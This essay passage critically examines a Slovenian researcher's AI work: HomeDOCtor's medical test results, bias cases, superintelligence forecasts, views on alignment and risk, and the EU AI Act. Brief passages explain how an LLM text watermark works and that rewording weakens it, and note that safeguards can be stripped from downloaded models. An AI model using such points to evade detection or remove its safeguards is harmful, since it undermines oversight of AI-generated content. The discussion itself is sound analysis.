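The developers tested HomeDOCtor on 100 short patient descriptions from an international collection. Two versions of it named the right illness 99 times, but ordinary ChatGPT did almost as well. A second test used 150 multiple-choice questions, mostly on internal medicine, from study materials at the Ljubljana medical faculty.

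| Model inside HomeDOCtor | Right answers | Model on its own | Right answers | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 136 (90.7%) | GPT-4o | 121 (80.7%) | 0.0135 |
| o3 mini high | 140 (93.3%) | o3 mini high | 131 (87.3%) | 0.0789 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 116 (77.3%) | Gemini 2.0 | 107 (71.3%) | 0.2352 |

Here *p* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two systems were really equally good. Because they made three comparisons, the developers required a *p* below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.0167, and only the first pair met that standard. The third pair provides little evidence about the Slovenian texts, because HomeDOCtor had a newer version of Gemini than its rival. The developers also used a test that assumes the two sets of answers are independent, although both systems answered the same questions. A paired test would probably have strengthened the first result, and would have weakened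 it only if ChatGPT had been right on most of the 14 questions that HomeDOCtor missed.

The Slovenian texts therefore seem to have helped GPT-4o. But the stronger o3 mini high got 131 right without them, so using a better model gave roughly two thirds of the same gain. Gams's course had already included a chart of results on the American medical licensing exam, where GPT-4 scored 90.8 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 74.7. Newer models have probably further reduced the benefit of the Slovenian texts, except where Slovenian practice differs from other countries'.

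Neither test involved a sick person. Patients leave things out and describe symptoms vaguely, while an exam question contains the information needed to answer it. One of the journal's reviewers criticised the paper for lacking a structured study with real patients and an analysis of wrong answers. Gams and colleagues replied that they planned a study with patients, but that "we have no access to the sessions". Yet they wrote in the abstract that HomeDOCtor eases the burden on health workers and finds serious cases that people might otherwise neglect. They can't know whether either claim is true without following up with users. The "overwhelmingly positive" feedback they report came from people who chose to send it.

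They also wrote that an informal review of wrong answers had found no harmful advice, and that most errors were on the side of caution. However, one of Gams's slides from May 2024, months before the public launch, shows a patient with headaches and dizziness who is waiting for an MRI scan of the head, uploads a medical report and asks what to do. The answer, labelled "HD", recommends that the patient continue to drink alcohol in moderation, exercise regularly and take paracetamol if needed. The program may have turned a mention of the patient's moderate drinking in the report into a recommendation. A single answer from an early version does not show how often this happens, but an exam with five options would not reveal this kind of error.

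HomeDOCtor has been open to the public since the end of 2024, but its developers still called it a research prototype in July 2025. They have since improved it within ChatMED, a European project, and added newer models such as GPT-4.1, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute. The HomeDOCtor website tells users to open an account with OpenAI, create a secret key and paste it into the program, and OpenAI charges for this use. Many older people in places without a doctor, who are among those the developers most want to reach, will give up at this point.

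HomeDOCtor deletes all data within an hour, and its developers describe users' questions as anonymous. But a question sent with a personal key passes through that person's OpenAI account, and HomeDOCtor can't delete what OpenAI stores. The developers say they keep no records because Slovenian law requires health data to stay in the country, while the best models often run in the United States.

### Bias, the press and political messages

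When Kapitanovič asked whether language models were biased and racist, Gams gave two examples. ChatGPT, asked whether a third world war or addressing a trans woman as a man was worse, had chosen the second. A Microsoft program that learned from readers' letters and online comments had quickly picked up hate speech. He attributed this to online commenters being further to the right. He probably meant Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day. If so, he left out the main cause, which was that users had deliberately fed it racist messages.

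The two cases lean in opposite political directions and probably have different causes. Tay repeated what people wrote to it, while ChatGPT's answer more likely came from the training stage in which people rate replies. Raters who mark down offensive remarks can make a model avoid them to an absurd degree. A single answer is weak evidence, though, because ChatGPT picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently next time.

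Bratko was more reluctant to speak of bias. He defended COMPAS, a risk assessment program used in American courts, against the news organisation ProPublica's accusation that it discriminated by ethnic origin. He said that algorithms find regularities in data mathematically, and that the result might at most indicate past bias among judges. That is a reasonable explanation of where the bias comes from, but a program that carries old prejudice into new decisions can still treat defendants unfairly. Markič said at the October 2026 round table that she was very sceptical of AI intervening in matters of people and society.

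Two years after Gams complained in *Delo* that the media reported only failures, he and his co-authors contrasted HomeDOCtor's reception with "widespread media narratives warning about the risks of AI". He gave no count of articles either time. If the coverage was as negative as he believes, it didn't put many people off, given how fast use has grown. The participants in the president's forum thought people wrongly regard AI as either a miracle cure or a threat, and that better reporting should explain what it can and can't do.

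Gams is much more pessimistic about society than about AI. In *Intelligent Revolution* he contrasted the rapid progress of AI with a human society that "appears to be stagnating" because of "decadent ideologies and negative societal trends". He listed an AI achievement for every year from 2019 to 2023, but for society he gave no comparable list or measurements, only a growing concern about the decline of the West. His sources were Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* and Patrick Deneen's *Why Liberalism Failed*, two polemical books by conservative writers. In the same paper he also argued that phones, the internet and GPT models have accelerated human progress. He may have meant that individuals advance while institutions decay, but he didn't say so.

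He also did not discuss how language models might affect those institutions. He mentioned a loss of social cohesion and falling trust, and both could get worse if anyone can produce thousands of convincing political texts. He is not known to have spoken about language models and elections, though he may have done so in a lecture. In his one known paper on democracy from these years, written in 2023, he and three colleagues extracted keywords from eleven descriptions of types of democracy.

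In 2023 Bratko warned of information pollution on a huge scale. He could easily imagine automatic political messages, flawlessly written and tailored to their targets. He expected the same of online fraud, which people had until then been able to recognise by how it was written. Slovene speakers had been especially protected because few foreign swindlers or propagandists could write the language well. Clumsy grammar gave many of them away until ChatGPT removed that protection. The steps Gams taught in his course, choosing a role, a tone and a reader, would also help a propagandist.

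Gams replied that people always try to restrict and criticise new things, whether cars, steam engines or AI. Bratko answered that he wanted to remove the harmful effects, not the technology. In the first quarter of 2026, 72 percent of people in Slovenia, and 87 percent of young people, came across false or doubtful content online. The statistics office did not separate content written by machines from content written by people, so the figures can't be used to tell how much of Bratko's fear has come true.

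## Superintelligence, danger and regulation

Gams defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human intelligence in all domains. He lectured on its prospects years before ChatGPT appeared, and thinks it is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. His position on regulation is less consistent, because he has asked for several of the rules in the European Union's AI Act but calls the act a brake on progress.

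### From a trend to a date

Gams based his early forecasts on hardware. *Keynote lectures*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, ties the prospects of superintelligence to rules such as Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He expected these rules to hold for decades.

Four years later, Gams and Kolenik (2021) collected 24 such rules in *Relations between Electronics, Artificial Intelligence and Information Society through Information Society Rules* and found that several were weakening. The number of computations per joule of energy had doubled every 1.57 years, but by 2000 a doubling took 2.6 years. Over a decade, the faster rate gives an 83-fold gain and the slower one a 14-fold gain. The capacity of magnetic disks had levelled off in about 2019. Gams and Kolenik still saw many ways to prolong progress in electronics. They expected AI to exceed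 people in more areas, as it already did occasionally in perceiving real-world signals. They also noted its progress in art and programming, where people presumed it couldn't do even modest work. Their remark about programming, written 21 months before ChatGPT, has held up very well.

By March 2023 Gams had dropped his caution about hardware. He told Kapitanovič that Moore's law still held and that development would stay exponential for decades. He said ChatGPT was not a superintelligence but the trend would lead to one, though he gave no year. He agreed with Elon Musk that we should compare how fast AI develops with how fast people do, and said that in a few years everyone would see what Musk meant.

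An exponential trend in computing power isn't enough to predict when superintelligence will arrive, because nobody knows how much power it needs. If power doubles every two years and one expert thinks superintelligence needs a thousand times more than another does, their predicted dates will be about 20 years apart, since a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If Bratko is right that language models lack an essential component, no amount of computing power will be enough to make them superintelligent.

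In the talk abstract from FEIT, Gams wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the next few years, and he named the American futurist Ray Kurzweil as his inspiration. The abstract mentions HomeDOCtor, so it probably dates from the end of 2024 or later and may be about as old as his conference paper of October 2025, in which Gams called the question open. There he cited Kurzweil's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about 2029 and superintelligence between 2030 and 2040. He also cited Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who expects it to take decades longer because AI doesn't understand the world well enough. In his summary, Gams gave the range for superintelligence as 2029–2040, although 2029 was Kurzweil's date for AGI.

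### Failed predictions

The 2025 paper is about how far to trust models of the climate, population and AI, and it opens with forecasts that failed. In the first, experts in late nineteenth-century London calculate that horse manure will lie three metres deep in the city by 1950. Gams points out that cars solved the problem and that the forecast made no sense even without them. Deep manure would have stopped the traffic that produced it, or someone would have carted it off and sold it to farmers. The story is probably a legend, since nobody has found the 1894 article in *The Times* that is usually given as its source. Gams's reasoning is still good, because forecasters who extend a trend without considering what might change it are often wrong.

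His use of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on resources and population, is weaker. He writes that it predicted the collapse of civilisation by the middle of the twenty-first century and that this did not happen, but in 2025 the middle of the century was still 25 years away. He also says that gold should have begun to run out in about 1981, oil in 1992 and lead in 1993. Those years come from a calculation of how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing:

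*t* = ln(*rs* + 1) / *r*

Here *s* is the number of years the reserves would last at constant consumption, and *r* is the yearly growth in consumption. For oil, *s* was 31 and *r* was 0.039, so *t* was about 20 years, which gives 1992. The report also gave a result of 50 years for five times the known reserves.

Gams's third example is the new ice age that some climatologists expected in the 1970s. He says the best models of the time predicted it. But he cites *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008), in which Thomas Peterson and colleagues found that far more studies from those years predicted warming than cooling.

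These examples are all alarms, and Gams includes no hopeful forecast that failed, though the history of AI has plenty. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Gams does conclude that forecasts about AI are unreliable, which applies to Kurzweil as well as the pessimists. But he gives error rates for climate models (under 4 percent for global warming) and population models (4 to 10 percent for the world), and none for AI. He also claims that the IQ of language models rises by 20 to 30 points per generation. Extrapolating from that claim would risk repeating the mistake of the manure forecast, because a shortage of chips, electricity, data or money could slow the rise. Gams himself accepts one alarm, about low birth rates and migration, which he considers the only serious danger to Slovenia and Europe among those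 he examined. He thinks small nations could die out within a few centuries.

The philosopher Bojan Žalec (2024) complains in *Človeški podobna umetna inteligenca in superinteligenca* that hopeful forecasts about AI can never be proved wrong. He notes that Kurzweil predicted human-like AI for 2029 and the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, for 2045. If neither comes, believers can repeatedly postpone the dates by a few decades. This is a fair criticism of people who say that superintelligence will come sooner or later, but it is less fair to Kurzweil, since anyone can check his first prediction in 2029.

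Žalec considers both human-like AI and superintelligence improbable. His case against human-like AI relies on Erik Larson's book on the myth of AI. Larson argues that nobody knows how to program abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. For example, someone who sees a wet street may guess that it has rained. The guess could be wrong, because a street-cleaning lorry may have passed, and people use common sense to choose among the possible causes. Machine learning, in Žalec's view, only finds regularities. He compares it to a turkey that is fed at nine every morning and concludes that it always will be, until the farmer kills it on Christmas Eve. The example is also a warning against relying on a trend, as Gams does.

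Žalec adds that learning systems are narrow, so one trained to play chess at a high level won't learn Go. This part of his argument is outdated, because a single language model can translate, write programs and prove theorems. His claim that AI doesn't choose its own problems is stronger, since people still set most of its goals.

Žalec argues against superintelligence by citing the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that intelligence grows steadily and won't explode. As knowledge accumulates, the remaining problems get harder and scientists need longer to train, which cancels out much of the benefit of better tools. By the measures Chollet accepts, physics advanced no more in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first. This is a good argument against an explosion but a weak one against superintelligence as Gams defines it, because steady growth can also pass the human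 level eventually. Žalec also asks why human-like AI should produce something smarter than itself when people never have. One answer is that developers can copy and edit a neural network, which people can't do with their own brains.

### Saviour or threat

In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence Might Save Us*, Gams argues that human civilisation will end in disaster unless superintelligence saves it as a "symbiotic partner". Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, by contrast, predicted that superintelligence would make people extinct. Gams writes that civilisation will probably destroy itself in about 10,000 years and has only a slim chance of lasting longer. He opens with environmental damage and with COVID-19, which almost nobody expected even though Bill Gates had warned of a pandemic. Sander, Pošćić and Martinović (2025) published the chapter in *Exploring Digital Legal Landscapes*, a book on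 digital law.

The figure of 10,000 years weakens the case for hurrying. If civilisation lasts 10,000 years on average and the danger is the same every year, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, so waiting a century for superintelligence would add about one percentage point of risk. If the extra century of research cut the chance that superintelligence itself destroys humanity from, say, 5 percent to 3, waiting would be safer. Gams could reply that most of the danger lies in the next few decades, but that is hard to reconcile with his own estimate.

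Gams's better argument for speed is that AI can benefit people alive now. In October 2025 he said it can help with medical innovation, climate change, demographic problems and the use of resources. He considered bias and misuse more realistic risks than an apocalypse and accused the media of spreading panic. He didn't explain in that paper why a machine able to rescue civilisation would want to, or who would control it. He also warned against alarmism in the paper, though he published a chapter predicting the end of civilisation the same year.

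Kapitanovič had mentioned the scientist Radovan Komel, who thought people should fear AI more than genetic engineering. Bratko answered the question about danger by recalling a dinner in 2013 with Stuart Russell, co-author of the most respected AI textbook. Russell told him that they had enjoyed AI until then, but suddenly it was no longer fun, as if they had invented the atomic bomb. He thought it was time to ask what to do with it. Bratko was quoting from memory after ten years and did not say whether he agreed. He had less reason than Russell to worry, since he didn't believe that language models would lead to superintelligence. The comparison is also loose, because a bomb has one purpose and its builders knew what it would do. But Russell had spent his career advancing the field, so his worry was not an outsider's fear of new technology.

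Franc Mali, a social scientist at the University of Ljubljana, describes the danger more carefully in *Ali nas uporaba velikih jezikovnih modelov v znanstvenem raziskovanju približuje časovni točki*, which he presented in 2024 at Information Society, the conference that Gams helps to organise. He declines to guess when machines might dominate people, since some experts say it won't happen even in a hundred years and others say two or three decades. He judges a catastrophic risk by how many people it affects, how much suffering it causes and how long the harm lasts, but an existential risk from AI only by the possibility of human extinction.

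Developers hope to avoid this by rewarding AI for decisions that benefit people. Mali objects that social values are varied, ill-defined and hard to express as numbers. A program that allocates hospital beds, for instance, would need a figure for how much a year of an old person's life is worth compared with a child's. He argues that companies make the problem worse by keeping their models secret, and that even specialists struggle to interpret what happens inside them. He therefore wants developers to open their models to the public.

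Mali doesn't describe how a badly aligned system would kill everyone. Openness also has a drawback, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. But Mali's objection holds whether superintelligence is five or fifty years away, and it also applies to Gams's symbiotic partner, which would need good values to be helpful.

### The rules Gams wants

Gams would completely rule out using AI as an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets by itself. He told Kapitanovič that almost all experts agree, but that politicians see things differently. He has lectured on the subject at the United Nations and still lists it on his own page. He did not say in the interview exactly which weapons he would rule out, for example whether he would allow one that picks a target but waits for a soldier's approval.

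He also said there was no doubt that we must know where the data used by AI come from. Bratko went further and welcomed committees to decide which data developers may use. In *Intelligent Revolution*, Gams called for ethical guidelines and "robust governance frameworks", and he warned that AI in credit scoring could widen economic inequality without careful regulation. But he wanted rules that first of all help research and development and don't add bureaucracy, and he gave no example of such a rule.

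In 2023, Bratko wanted every computer-generated text to carry the label "computer generated". Russell had suggested this at a conference some years earlier, and Bratko found it interesting that the debate had since died down. The proposal prompted Gams's remark about cars and steam engines. The history of cars supports Bratko, who wasn't asking for a ban. Governments let people drive but required number plates on their cars, and a label would likewise help to trace a text to its source.

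Anyone can delete a written label, so researchers have tried to hide a mark in the choice of words. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a method that works roughly like this:

1. Before each word, the program uses the previous word to split the vocabulary into two parts, here two equal halves, in a way that looks random.
2. It then favours words from the first half.
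3. A detector that knows the rule repeats the split and counts the favoured words. A human writer will use about 50 percent.

The probability that chance alone puts at least 130 of 200 words in the favoured half is below 1 in 50,000. In a 20-word message, the same share is 13 words, and chance alone produces at least that many in 13 percent of texts. The method therefore works much better on essays than on the short political messages that worried Bratko. Rewording the text also weakens the mark.

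### The AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. The table gives the dates set in the 2024 text. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, and the percentage is of worldwide yearly turnover.

| Duty | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Document general-purpose models and publish a summary of their training data | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
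| Tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and mark generated content | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Control risks in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

As of December 2026, the bans and the duties on general-purpose models apply, and chatbots must disclose that they are machines. Since August, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The table is less reliable for the other duties, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in most cases to December 2027, and giving programs already on the market until February 2027 to start marking what they generate.

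The labelling rule is much narrower than Bratko's. Developers must mark generated text so that software can detect it, unless the program only helps with standard editing. Publishers must disclose that a machine wrote a text only if the text informs the public about matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Gams could probably still have a chatbot polish his papers without a label. A campaign office could avoid disclosure by checking its messages and taking responsibility for them.

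Gams wrote in October 2025 that long reviews and fines of up to 7 percent of revenue were harming European AI. The 7 percent maximum applies only to banned practices, while companies that break the rules on language models can be fined up to 3 percent. For small companies, the maximum is either a fixed sum or the percentage of revenue, whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €700,000 even for a banned practice.

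Gams claimed, without giving a source, that companies such as the French developer Mistral AI are moving operations to the United States or Asia. This appears to be wrong about Mistral. The company has opened offices abroad, but its headquarters are still in Paris. In 2025 it announced a large computing centre near the city and took a €1.3 billion investment from the Dutch company ASML. Gams also named a "European Commission for innovation" among the act's critics. No body has that name, and the European Commission drafted the act.

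When Gams wrote, only the act's bans and its first duties on general-purpose models applied, and the Commission could not yet enforce those duties. American companies had taken the lead before the act existed. China, which he names as a competitor alongside the United States, has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Still, companies may hold back investment before a law takes effect, and the Commission gave his complaint some support when it proposed the delays about six weeks after his paper.

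The act also contains much of what he has asked for. It makes developers disclose some information about where their training data came from, treats credit scoring as high-risk, and exempts AI built solely for scientific research. He also has a practical interest in the act, because HomeDOCtor could count as high-risk if regulators classed it as a medical device. The act doesn't cover military systems, so it doesn't restrict autonomous weapons.
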